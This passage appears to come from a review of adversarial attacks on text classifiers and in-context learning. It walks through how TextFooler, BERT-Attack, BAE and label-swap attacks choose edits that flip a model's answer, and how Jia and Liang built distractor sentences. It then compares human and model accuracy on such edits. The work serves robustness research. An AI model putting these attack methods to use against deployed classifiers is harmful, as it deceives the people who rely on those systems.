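- People and the model answered different sets of items.
- There is no reported check that the edits kept the correct answers.
- The instruction left open whether the demonstrations were part of the context to rely on.
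- The number of students and the versions each of them read are unknown.
- With 100 answers per condition, the study would miss a real drop of 9 points more than half the time.
- The results are totals for each condition, with no answers to individual items.
- The attacks tuned the edits to a model, and the main comparison includes no second model that, like the students, played no part in the search.

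## Word substitutions: making them, screening them and what readers answered

Yu and colleagues' study of 100 texts suggested that word substitutions have little effect on people, but the sample was too small to measure a small effect. Larger studies have tested this kind of edit on readers, with very different results. One estimated that only about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks preserve the meaning of the text, while another found that 93% left a review's sentiment unchanged. Most of the disagreement comes from where an attack gets its substitutes and what the researchers asked the readers.

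### How TextFooler picks its words

Jin and colleagues designed TextFooler for an attacker who cannot see inside the target model but can submit texts and read its confidence in each label. The attack begins by finding out which words the model relies on. It deletes each word in turn and scores the word by how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls:

I(w) = F(X) − F(X without w)

Here X is the text, w is the deleted word and F is the model's confidence in the correct label. If the deletion alone changes the model's answer, the attack also adds the rise in confidence in the new label. It skips function words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them would break the grammar, and takes the remaining words in order of importance. For each word, it does the following:

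1. It looks up the 50 nearest neighbours in a set of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together.
2. It discards neighbours that are a different part of speech.
3. It tries each remaining neighbour in the sentence. A separate program, the Universal Sentence Encoder, compares the new sentence with the old one, and the attack discards neighbours that change the sentence too much.
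4. It submits the surviving versions to the target model. If any of them changes the model's answer, the attack keeps the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the substitute that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

Jin and colleagues print a review that reads "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality". TextFooler replaced "contrived", "situations" and "totally" with "engineered", "circumstances" and "fully", and the model's answer went from negative to positive. A reader would hardly hesitate over the new version. Other substitutions go wrong, often because the embeddings have a single entry for a word with several senses. In a sentence about a man who shows ransom money to another man, "shows" became "testify". *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland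 and colleagues, 2020) includes a film review in which "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

Most of the drop in accuracy comes from ranking the words to choose which ones to replace. When Jin and colleagues skipped the ranking and replaced the same share of words at random, BERT's accuracy fell to 68.3% on short film reviews and 59.2% on SNLI, compared with 11.5% and 4.0% with the ranking. A study of readers should therefore include a version of each item with the same number of words replaced at random. If people do equally badly on both versions, odd wording is misleading them, and the attack has not found a weakness they share with the model.

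Anyone who repeats the attack should also record its settings. Jin and colleagues give 0.7 as the lowest similarity they allow between a word and its substitute, on a scale where 1 means identical. Morris and colleagues give TextFooler's threshold as 0.5, which allows many additional substitutes that are less similar to the original word.

### Substitutes that fit the sentence but not the meaning

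BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE get their substitutes from a masked language model, which is trained to fill gaps in text. Each attack blanks out a word and takes the model's most likely fillers as candidates. BERT-Attack considers 48 candidates and BAE considers 50, according to Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*.

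These fillers suit the grammar and topic but can mean the opposite of the original word. For example, both "superb" and "dreadful" fit in "The acting was ___". In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) note that BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms when it fills a gap, so they filtered out antonyms when they ran BERT-Attack. TextFooler has less of this problem because its embeddings come from a method that pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart.

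Checking the similarity of whole sentences does not ensure that a substitution preserves the meaning. BAE requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.936, compared with 0.878 for TextFooler and only 0.2 for BERT-Attack, yet the people who rated single substitutions for Hauser and colleagues thought BAE's preserved the meaning worst. This is probably because a sentence with one changed word still shares all its other words with the original, so the similarity score stays high even if that word reverses the meaning.

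The PWWS attack takes synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and the PSO attack uses HowNet, which breaks words down into small units of meaning.

### What 378 readers answered

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* reports the fullest test of readers. The researchers ran nine attacks on sentiment classifiers built from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using film reviews from IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes and service reviews from Yelp, all up to 50 words long. They grouped the successful edits by the share of words changed, in bands of five percentage points up to 40%, and drew up to 50 texts for each attack and band, 3,168 in all. Of the 378 adults who took part, 178 came through channels such as LinkedIn and university networks, and the other 200 came from Prolific, a site that recruits paid participants.

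The questionnaire opened by explaining that a "computer-altered" text is one in which a program has replaced some words with others. Each participant then saw ten texts one at a time, five original and five edited, in mixed order. For each text, the questions came in this order:

1. Is the sentiment positive or negative?
2. Does the text respect grammar rules?
3. How clear is its meaning, from 1 to 4?
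4. Did a person write it, or has a computer altered it?
5. If a computer altered it, which words changed?

Next, participants saw four new edited texts, learned how many words the attack had changed in each and tried to identify them. Finally, they compared the same four texts with the originals and judged whether each edit had added grammatical errors and whether it had kept the meaning.

This order is sensible because nobody could compare the two versions of a text before judging its sentiment. But the opening explanation and the repeated question about alterations must have made people look for odd words from the start. They flagged 21% of the untouched originals as computer-altered. They probably read more carefully, and certainly more suspiciously, than someone browsing reviews.

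| Attack | Sentiment correct | Judged computer-altered | Clarity (1–4) | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (originals) | 88.8% | 21.4% | 3.44 | – |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.71 | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
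| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 | 1.7 |
| All edited texts | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.60 | 2.11 |

The drop of 17 points is an average over two groups of attacks with quite different results. For IGA, Kuleshov, TextFooler and FGA, accuracy was within five points of accuracy on the originals, and none of the differences was statistically significant. For the three attacks that use a masked language model, accuracy was about 60% overall, and for two of them, BAE and CLARE, it was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

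Readers gave only 192 sentiment answers for TextFooler's texts, so the 2.9-point drop has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 8 points. That rules out a drop as large as the target model's, but the effect could still be large enough to matter in practice.

The low scores for BAE and CLARE could mean that the edits changed the correct answer or that they left readers unable to tell. A score of 55% would result if the edits reversed the sentiment of 43% of the texts and people read every text as accurately as they read the originals, or if the edits made 86% of the texts so obscure that people guessed. The other ratings suggest reversal. CLARE's texts were rated second clearest among the nine attacks, but CLARE and BAE were rated worst at keeping the meaning. People seem to have understood these texts well enough, but often found a different opinion in them. If so, most of their "errors"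 were correct readings of a changed text and are not evidence that the edits fooled anyone.

The attack that raised more suspicion misled participants less. They suspected 61.5% of TextFooler's texts but still identified the sentiment correctly about as often as usual. They suspected BAE's texts less often but disagreed with the original label far more often. When they suspected a text, they picked out only 45% of the changed words, or 52% in the part of the study where they knew how many to look for.

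The number of words changed had no measurable effect on accuracy or on how many of the altered words people found, but heavier editing made texts look more suspicious and less clear. This makes sense because a single badly chosen word can reverse the meaning of a short review that ten near-synonyms may only make clumsy. The sample leaned towards heavy editing. Of the 1,656 sentiment answers on edited texts, 452 were about texts at the highest editing level, with 35% to 40% of the words changed. TextFooler changed only 16.7% of the words on average when Jin and colleagues used it against BERT on short film reviews, so the overall suspicion rate of 60% is probably higher than it would be for ordinary attacks.

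Some of the paper's results on grammar look like a coding error. The paper reports that people found more grammatical errors in texts they took to be human and fewer in heavily edited texts, and that CLARE's texts had the most errors even though CLARE added the fewest. All three results would make sense if participants answered "yes" to mean that the text respected grammar rules, as the question asked, but the analysis counted "yes" as a report of errors. The researchers published the answers, so anyone can check this. Until someone does, it is safer to rely on the side-by-side judgments, in which people found that 41% of edits had added errors.

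### Factual questions and longer reviews

Sentiment is partly a matter of opinion, so it helps to also test people on questions that a passage answers. Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, gave graduate students in machine learning 250 items from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages. TextFooler had edited 167 of them, changing at most 10% of the words, and the other 83 were unedited controls. The edits targeted a RoBERTa model, a relative of BERT, that the researchers had trained to resist attacks. The students had to answer from the passage alone, rate their confidence and say whether someone had tampered with the text.

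Accuracy was 85% on the controls and 74% on the edited items. Because there were so few items, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is wide, from about 1 to 21 points. The effect is probably real but could be very small. Average confidence fell from 90% to 75%. The students thought 29% of the edited items had been tampered with, compared with 6% of the controls.

Raman and colleagues conclude that many attacks are either easy to notice or change the correct answer, and that their model is therefore more robust than its scores suggest. But readers also became less confident. They would have been just as sure of the new answer if an edit had clearly reversed a passage's meaning, so some of these passages had more likely become hard to follow. Nobody independently checked which edited passages still supported the original answer, so it is unclear how much of the 11 points came from misled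 readers and how much from altered answers.

The model's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 54.0% over the whole test set, including the failed attacks. The students' accuracy fell much less, even though they saw only the successful edits.

Edits to longer texts seem to mislead readers less often. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* had crowdworkers edit 170 full IMDb reviews and ran four attacks on the same reviews. Other people then rated the sentiment of every version from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.55 raters per text. The original sentiment survived in 93% of TextFooler's successful edits, 86% of those by a genetic search algorithm and 82% of those by BAE and by PSO, compared with 58% of the edits that people wrote.

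BAE's 82% is far above the 55% in the study of short reviews. IMDb reviews average 215 words, and BAE changed only about 4% of the words, so readers had plenty of other evidence. Averaging several raters' scores also reduces the effect of individual mistakes, and the researchers left out the 80 texts whose average score was exactly 3, which were presumably the least clear.

One excerpt from these reviews shows how the rest of a text can outweigh a bad substitution. The reviewer is amazed that big stars would appear in one of the "dullest" films ever. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", and PSO changed it to "deepest". Both replacements reverse the word's meaning, but raters gave both versions the lowest possible sentiment score.

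Selecting only successful attacks lowers the share of edits that keep the sentiment. Among the crowdworkers' edits, 90% of those that failed to fool the model kept the sentiment, compared with 58% of those that succeeded. The algorithms showed the same tendency, with BAE keeping the sentiment in 97% of its failures and 82% of its successes. Some edits succeed because they change what the review says. The crowdworkers needed only about 11 queries to the model for each success that kept the sentiment, while TextFooler needed 515.

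### How the question changes the verdict

Jin and colleagues asked two judges whether each edited film review was similar to the original, and the edits scored 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Morris and colleagues object that two sentences can seem similar because they differ by only a few words, even if those words matter. They instead asked people how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits to the same kind of review averaged 3.37, or 0.59 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The two studies targeted different models, but the wording of the question probably accounts for much of the gap.

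Morris and colleagues then tightened the attack until people agreed, on average, that it preserved the meaning. They required a word similarity of at least 0.9 and a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, and added a grammar checker. Against BERT, the attack's success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp. The limit on word similarity accounted for most of the drop. Removing it raised the success rate on film reviews to 52.9%, whereas removing the grammar checker raised it by only one percentage point.

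Hauser and colleagues showed people only the changed words, alone or in a fragment of 11 words, because they suspected that people who compare two long texts don't bother with details. People rated whether the meaning was preserved on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree". The average rating in context was 3.47 for TextFooler, 2.70 for PWWS, 2.55 for BERT-Attack and 1.85 for BAE. Only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions scored above 5.

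From this they estimated how many complete attacks are valid, counting an attack only if every substitution in it passes. If v is the share of single substitutions that pass and p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, then

share of valid attacks = p(1)·v + p(2)·v² + p(3)·v³ + …

When v is 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid, and one that changes three has little more than a 1% chance. Over all successful attacks, the estimated chance was about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE. The formula wrongly treats substitutions as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimate too high, because a reader who sees several changes at once is less likely to accept them all.

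The 4% is compatible with readers getting 86% of answers right on TextFooler's short reviews. Replacing "dullest" with "neatest" fails Hauser and colleagues' test outright, but readers still recognised the review as negative. A study of whether readers are fooled requires only that the correct answer stay the same after an edit, so it can keep many edits that fail this test.

### Why the attacks' own evaluations looked better

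Papers that introduce an attack usually include a human check, but most of these checks are small. In the list compiled for *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, TextFooler had two judges, BERT-Attack, BAE and PSO had three each, and IGA and FGA had none. TextBugger, with 297 participants, is a rare exception. With 100 texts and a couple of judges, even an unbiased result is uncertain by several points. A paper that tests only its own attack on its own choice of data also has no other result to compare with.

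The procedures were also lenient. Jin and colleagues mixed original and edited texts in one set, so a judge could remember the original when the edited version appeared. Asking about similarity raised the scores further. Few papers tested whether readers could tell that a text had been altered.

In one of the small studies, Jin and colleagues found that people gave the same label to 92% of film reviews before and after TextFooler edited them. The larger study also found that TextFooler reduced readers' accuracy little or not at all, although it used texts from a different target model and no participant read both versions. The small studies' claim that TextFooler's edits keep the meaning and look natural did not hold up.

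### Screening the edits

Wang and colleagues did the most thorough published screening when they built AdvGLUE, a set of edited items for testing models. For word substitutions, they ran five attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, and put the successful edits through four filters. An edit had to fool all three of their models and change no more than 15% of the words. At least four of five annotators then had to agree on a label, and that label had to be the original one. Annotators first practised on 20 items with feedback and had to get 85% right. Between 33 and 70 of the 100 applicants for each task passed.

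The table shows where the edits dropped out, as a share of all successful edits.

| Task | Did not fool all three models | Too many words changed | Annotators disagreed | Annotators chose a new label | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment (SST-2) | 61.5% | 16.0% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 10.4% |
| Passage and claim (RTE) | 56.0% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 41.4% | 39.4% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
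| Question and answer (QNLI) | 63.6% | 18.6% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 5.4% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 50.7% | 34.0% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 5.0% |

Of the edits that people judged, between 53% (SST-2) and 71% (MNLI) failed, a high rate that should worry anyone who plans to use such edits unchecked. Wang and colleagues write that around 90% of the edits change the meaning or mislead annotators, but their own figures do not support that. At least three-quarters of the edits dropped out before any annotator saw them, mostly for failing to fool a second or third model.

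AdvGLUE is a poor source of items for comparing people with models. Its edits had to fool three models, which selects for the models' errors, and annotators had to give the original answer, which removes every item that might have fooled people. Wang and colleagues report human accuracy of 85% to 92% on the finished set, depending on the task, but they measure it by checking one annotator's answer against the majority of the same five annotators. At least four of the five had to agree, so that figure could hardly fall below 80%.

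A study of readers can keep the useful parts of this procedure and change the rest:

1. Take substitutes from embeddings that separate synonyms from antonyms, and avoid masked language models unless a further filter removes antonyms.
2. Set the minimum word similarity at about 0.7 or 0.8, as Wang and colleagues did for TextFooler. Morris and colleagues' 0.9 gives cleaner edits, but Hauser and colleagues found that it also throws out substitutions that people accept.
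3. Change no more than 10% to 15% of the words.
4. Keep edits that failed to fool the target model, and add the version with words replaced at random.
5. Put each edit to the separate, unhurried panel described earlier, and highlight the changes when its members compare the two versions. Ask about the correct answer and the meaning separately.
6. Drop items whose correct answer has changed or become unclear. Keep those that merely sound odd, and report how many items each step removed.

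Screening will remove many items. On RTE, 42% of the edits that reached the annotators passed, so researchers who need 100 items of this kind should prepare about 240. The true loss may be smaller, since edits that fool three models at once are probably more likely than others to change the correct answer.

### Newer models

All the reader studies in this section used BERT, its close relatives or older models. Raman and colleagues explain that each attack took about a day on one graphics processor, even on models with fewer than a billion parameters, and that a practical attack on much larger models would be extremely hard to build. The large drops in accuracy reported for TextFooler and BERT-Attack were therefore measured on models that few people would now choose.

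The more recent evidence described earlier is mixed. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* reports that synonyms and paraphrases still lower models' accuracy, while Gemini mostly kept its answers to paraphrased mathematics problems. Neither result includes readers' answers to the same edited items, so neither shows whether current models are now as consistent as people.

A first step could be to have a current model judge the same 3,168 edited reviews, which are public along with the participants' answers. This could be done in an afternoon. None of the edits target that model, so it would judge them on the same terms as the readers did. However, its training data may have included the original reviews, and a high score would not necessarily show that it had judged the edited texts well. On the texts by BAE and CLARE, people gave the original label only 55% of the time, probably because many of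 the reviews now express a different opinion. A model that gave the original label 90% of the time would be missing those changes or reproducing labels from its training data. A better measure is how often the model and the readers give the same answer to the same edited text.

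## Swapped labels in the examples shown before the question

Unlike a word substitution, a label swap doesn't change the item, so nobody needs to check whether the passage still supports the original answer. But a reader who sees wrong answers in the examples may sensibly conclude that the task isn't what it seemed. This makes the largest effect that Yu and colleagues found in people hard to interpret. People's accuracy was 63% with swapped labels and 75% when the attack kept the balance of labels.

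### How the attack chooses labels

The attack that Yu and colleagues used treats the labels much as TextFooler treats words:

1. It replaces each demonstration's label in turn with a meaningless word and measures how far the model's probabilities for the possible answers move.
2. It takes the label that moved them most and swaps it for a different one.
3. If the swap lowers the model's probability for the correct answer, the attack keeps it. Otherwise it restores the original label.
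4. It goes on to the next most influential label, and stops when the model answers wrongly or when it reaches the limit on changes.

The balanced version must also keep the number of "true" and "false" labels unchanged. Without that rule, the attack can give every demonstration the same wrong answer, which might sway a model or a reader through repetition. The rule can also block the attack completely. In the Katharine Hepburn example described earlier, the attack changed two of the four demonstration labels from "true" to "false", but the balanced version could not have changed any because all four started as "true".

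With more demonstrations, the attack has more labels to swap and lowers accuracy further. On the SST-2 film reviews, with randomly chosen demonstrations, unrestricted swaps cut LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy from over 90% to 25% with two demonstrations, 16% with four and 7% with eight. Balanced swaps cut it to 74%, 61% and 34%.

Other studies change labels without a search. Some give each demonstration a random label, which in a two-answer task is still correct about half the time. Others reverse every label by a fixed rule, so that all the "true" demonstrations are labeled "false" and all the "false" ones are labeled "true".

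Most of the drop in accuracy seems to come from the search for which labels to swap. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) compared correct labels with wrong ones on several models. On RTE, demonstrations with correct labels raised Llama 2's accuracy by 20.6 points over no demonstrations, and demonstrations with wrong labels raised it by 17.8. Yu and colleagues' attack cut LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy on the same dataset from 73% to about 6%. The two studies may have differed in model size and number of demonstrations, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. As with word substitutions, a human study should therefore include a condition with the same number of labels swapped at random.

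### When a changed answer is not a mistake

A reader who has learned a reversed rule from the examples can justify answering "false" to the bridge item. But with only two possible answers, researchers can't tell from that answer whether the reader applied the reversed rule or misread the passage.

Adding a third possible answer distinguishes the two. Suppose the possible answers are "true", "false" and "can't tell", and three invented demonstrations all use the passage "The museum opens at nine on weekdays and at ten on Saturdays".

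| Claim | Ordinary answer | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| The museum opens later on Saturdays | True | Can't tell |
| The museum is free on Saturdays | Can't tell | False |
| The museum opens at eight on weekdays | False | True |

The item is the original bridge passage with the claim "Engineers found damage to the old bridge". The answer is "true" by the ordinary meaning of the words and "can't tell" by the demonstrated rule, so "false" fits neither.

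Let φ be the rule that turns each ordinary answer into the one shown. With O(x) for the correct answer and r(x) for the reader's, as before, each set of answers gets two scores:

ordinary score = share of answers with r(x) = O(x)

rule score = share of answers with r(x) = φ(O(x))

With two possible answers, the scores always add up to 100%, so the rule score contains no new information. With three, there is a remainder, and in these invented results it tells the two explanations apart:

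| Labels shown and how readers respond | Ordinary score | Rule score | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Reversed labels, some readers follow the rule | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Reversed labels, some readers are confused | 60% | 20% | 20% |

Confused readers may favour "can't tell", which is also the rule's answer for the bridge claim. The study should therefore use equal numbers of items with each correct answer. When the correct answer is "false", the rule's answer is "true", so "can't tell" matches neither answer.

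Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, applied the same reasoning to GPT-J, an early open model. On nine datasets with more than two answers, they measured how often the model chose the answer that matched the swapped labels. Relative to chance, this rate doubled by the time the model had seen 40 demonstrations, so the model was copying the wrong labels rather than answering at random.

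The two scores show what readers answered but not why. Someone may follow the rule on purpose, or copy the answer to a similar example without thinking. It helps to ask readers at the end how they used the examples and whether they thought any answers were wrong. Asking after every item would prompt them to look for a rule.

How reasonable it is to follow the examples also depends on whether they are consistent. In the two label swaps that Yu and colleagues print, only two of the four labels are wrong, so a simple reversal of true and false does not explain them. The four Hepburn claims all follow from their passages, yet the answers shown are false, true, false, true. A student who answered "false" could hardly claim to be following a rule. Even if the student inferred a stricter standard, under which money that goes into a trust for the family does not count as going to the family, the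 item's own claim would still be true, because its passage mentions no trust. If these examples are typical, copying and confusion are likelier explanations of the 63% than a deliberate switch to a new rule.

### What models did with wrong labels

Early results suggested that models hardly used the labels. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models, each used in two ways, on 26 datasets with 16 demonstrations before each question. Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. When every label was wrong, GPT-J's classification score fell by nearly 10 points but was still higher than with no demonstrations. Min and colleagues concluded that the demonstrations helped mainly by showing the kind of input text, the possible answers and how to format them.

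*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), a study led by Google researchers, reversed labels consistently, with 16 demonstrations for each possible answer. Small models mostly kept to the labels' ordinary meaning, while large ones followed the reversed labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it gave the reversed answer 77.5% of the time. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, since random labels contain no rule to learn, and GPT-3, the largest model that Min and colleagues tested, behaved like a small model in this experiment too. Training models to follow instructions made them less likely to follow the reversed labels. With all labels reversed, the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell to 31%, while its instruction-trained versions never did worse than chance.

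The accuracy of 22.5% is better evidence of an ability than of a failure, because the model had worked out an unusual rule from the examples and applied it to new texts. Under the usual attack success rate, the same result would look like a severe failure.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The table gives the results for one of them, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, with eight demonstrations. The "neither" column is the result of subtracting the two scores from the total.

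| Task | Possible answers | Correct labels: accuracy | Reversed labels: ordinary score | Reversed labels: rule score | Reversed labels: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2 | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% | – |
| Inference (MNLI) | 3 | 77.6% | 58.9% | 27.0% | 14.1% |
| Inference (SNLI) | 3 | 74.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% | 22.3% |
| News topics (AG News) | 4 | 85.6% | 43.9% | 20.8% | 35.3% |

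The film-review result could be rule-following, confusion or a mixture. On MNLI, the model chose the rule's answer about twice as often as the remaining wrong answer, so it seems to have partly adopted the rule. On AG News, it chose the rule's answer 20.8% of the time and the other two wrong answers about 17.6% each, which looks much more like confusion. The eight demonstrations were drawn at random, so each of the four topics had about two on average, and some sets will have left a topic out. The model therefore often had little chance to learn the whole rule.

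Krishna Kumar draws the stronger conclusion that models of this size cannot learn reversed labels at all, because their "semantic override rate" was zero in every test. But the rate counts answers that match both the correct label and the reversed one, which always differ, so even a model that followed the rule perfectly would score zero. The other figures show considerable rule-following. LLaMA-3.1-8B without instruction training gave the reversed answer on 21.5% of film reviews after one demonstration and 62.6% after eight.

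*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also reversed labels, in a three-answer task on financial sentiment. The model needed many more examples to adopt the reversed labels than to take on a persona. All these results come from models that are old or small by the standards of late 2026. They are a poor guide to what a current model would do, because larger models followed reversed labels more and instruction training made models follow them less.

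### What people did when the instructions misled them

The closest large human study changed the instructions and left out the demonstrations. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, showed people and four models a passage and a claim. They scored every answer by whether the claim followed from the passage, whatever the instruction had asked. There were 22 instructions of four kinds:

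- Instructive: for example, whether the passage implies the claim.
- Misleading: a clear question about something else, such as whether the passage is a positive review or the claim is grammatical.
- Irrelevant: a remark that sets no task, such as a complaint about single-family zoning.
- None: only the passage and the claim.

For the misleading instructions, the researchers chose texts for which following the instruction and judging the claim give opposite answers. One passage explains that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe, and the claim is that a female rabbit is a buck. The instruction asks whether the passage and the claim share many similar words. A reader who follows it answers "yes" instead of the "no" that judging the claim would give.

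The researchers collected 597 responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and discarded 93 from people who finished all five questions in under about 33 seconds. Only the first question counted towards the main result, so that no one could learn the task from earlier questions. The other four checked whether participants could do the misleading tasks and judge claims. Workers earned 50 cents plus 10 cents for each correct answer.

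The table gives the median accuracy, over the instructions of each kind, at judging whether the claim followed.

| Instruction | People | T0++ | Flan-T5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | 78% | 83% | 92% | 83% | 92% |
| Misleading | 27% | 60% | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| Irrelevant | 76% | 71% | 54% | 71% | 71% |
| None | 73% | 79% | 50% | 71% | 67% |

People ignored the irrelevant remarks and judged the claim about as well as when they were asked to. If the responses were spread evenly over the items, each of these two kinds of instruction received about 155 answers, so the study could have missed a real difference of several points. Misleading instructions had a large effect. Accuracy at judging the claim was 27%, but most people were doing what the instruction asked, so this figure doesn't show that they failed to understand the texts. Accuracy was even lower among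 participants who answered both checks on the misleading tasks correctly.

T0++, Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 kept judging the claim far more often than people did. GPT-4 was close to people overall, but not on every instruction. When the question was whether the passage had the same meaning as the claim, people scored 0% at judging the claim and GPT-4 scored 100%. All four models are now outdated, and GPT-4's overall result is a reason not to assume that the contrast between people and models still holds.

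### What people did when examples conflicted with what they knew

Webson and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which undergraduates each answered 32 questions under one instruction. Eight of the students learned after each answer whether it was correct, which always depended on whether the claim followed, whatever their instruction was. One student told to spot paraphrases soon began judging whether the claim followed. One student told to check grammar became confused and scored much lower, while another eventually worked out the real task.

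The pilot is too small to estimate how common each response is, and its feedback consisted of correct answers to a different question. But it shows that people can treat labels as evidence of what the researcher wants, even when the labels contradict a plain instruction. Someone who does this after seeing swapped labels could reasonably give a "wrong" answer.

Experience also affects whether people follow an example that contradicts what they have learned. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2026), participants saw a ring of pictures and digits and had to give the digit that went with a central picture. They could memorise each picture's digit or discover that the digit was always three steps clockwise from the matching picture in the ring. Four groups of 30 people practised on mixtures of pictures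 that ranged from highly varied to highly repetitive.

In some test trials, the ring pointed to a different digit from the one in training, so the two strategies led to different answers. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield treated neither answer as correct and scored both, noting that the two scores need not add up to 100%. People who had practised on varied pictures mostly followed the ring, and the more repetitive the practice, the more people relied on memory. A second experiment with new participants confirmed this result. Small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, showed the same pattern.

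Readers have had a lifetime of repetitive practice with words like "true" and "false". If the result carries over from pictures and digits, most readers should keep the ordinary meanings unless the examples or the instruction give them a strong reason to switch. Yu and colleagues showed students wrong labels on real texts, but scored their answers in only one way.

### Choosing the conditions

A three-answer task with the following conditions would separate the possible explanations:

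| Examples shown | What the condition measures |
|---|---|
| None | How readers answer unaided |
| Correct labels | Whether examples help |
| Half the labels swapped at random | The effect of inconsistent labels |
| The same number swapped by the attack | Whether the labels that sway the model also sway people |
| All labels reversed by one rule | Whether readers adopt the rule |

A condition without examples shows whether swapped labels mislead readers or merely fail to help them. If readers score 90% with correct examples, 75% with swapped ones and 88% with none, the swapped labels misled them. If they also score 75% with none, the swapped examples didn't help or harm them. Models often do better with examples even when the labels are wrong, so the same drop in accuracy can mean different things for a model and for people.

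Readers need at least three examples, one for each answer, to see a whole three-answer rule. Six show it twice, so readers can confirm it. Longer sets become tiring. RTE texts average about 96 words, so eight would put nearly 800 words before the question. Short passages would allow larger sets. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct still scored 86.6% on film reviews after one reversed example but fell to 47.4% after eight, so a study with very few examples may find no effect because readers had too little to learn from.

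The original labels need to be beyond dispute. In one of Yu and colleagues' unedited examples, a passage describes millions of tons of poisonous mining waste, yet the claim that mine waste-water is an environmental hazard is labeled "false". A strict reader might accept that, but many would take it for an error and start to distrust the examples even with no labels swapped.

Each reader should see only one condition, because a reader who notices one wrong label will read later examples differently. A separate group could see the labels "foo", "bar" and "baz", similar to the "foo" and "bar" used in the Google-led study. These words have no ordinary meaning, so readers can succeed only by learning the rule. If they fail, the examples were probably too few or too hard to teach it.

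The instructions readers get about the examples determine which answers count as errors. If readers are told to judge each claim by its own passage because some example answers may be wrong, following the reversed labels is an error. If they are told to use the labels as the examples do, they make an error when they keep to the ordinary meaning. Without guidance, both responses are defensible, and the study should report the two scores without counting anyone as fooled. Webson and colleagues' results suggest that people mostly follow clear instructions, so a warning may remove much of the effect. Comparing readers with and without the warning would test this, provided the model receives the same wording.

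## Irrelevant sentences and examples

Like swapped labels, off-topic demonstrations leave the item unchanged. Readers can skip them once they see that they are off topic, and in Yu and colleagues' study they did not lower the students' accuracy. A distractor sentence inside the item is a harder test, because readers have to take it in before they can tell that it is irrelevant, and it can repeat names, numbers and phrases from the question. It is also harder to prepare, because an added sentence can change the correct answer.

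Models don't reliably ignore off-topic material. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that small Llama models gave a higher probability to words that had appeared earlier in the prompt, even when those words were random. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that random documents, though not designed to mislead, sharply reduced the accuracy of strong reasoning models.

### A distractor built from the question

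*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) is an early study that gives the clearest comparison of people and models on the same items with distracting text. It uses SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which the answer is always a phrase from the paragraph. For example, one question is which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the correct answer is John Elway. When Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the paragraph, a model that had answered correctly changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

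They built each distractor in four steps:

1. A program alters the question so that a statement based on it cannot answer the original. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. In "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a prepared list, in this case "Central Park".
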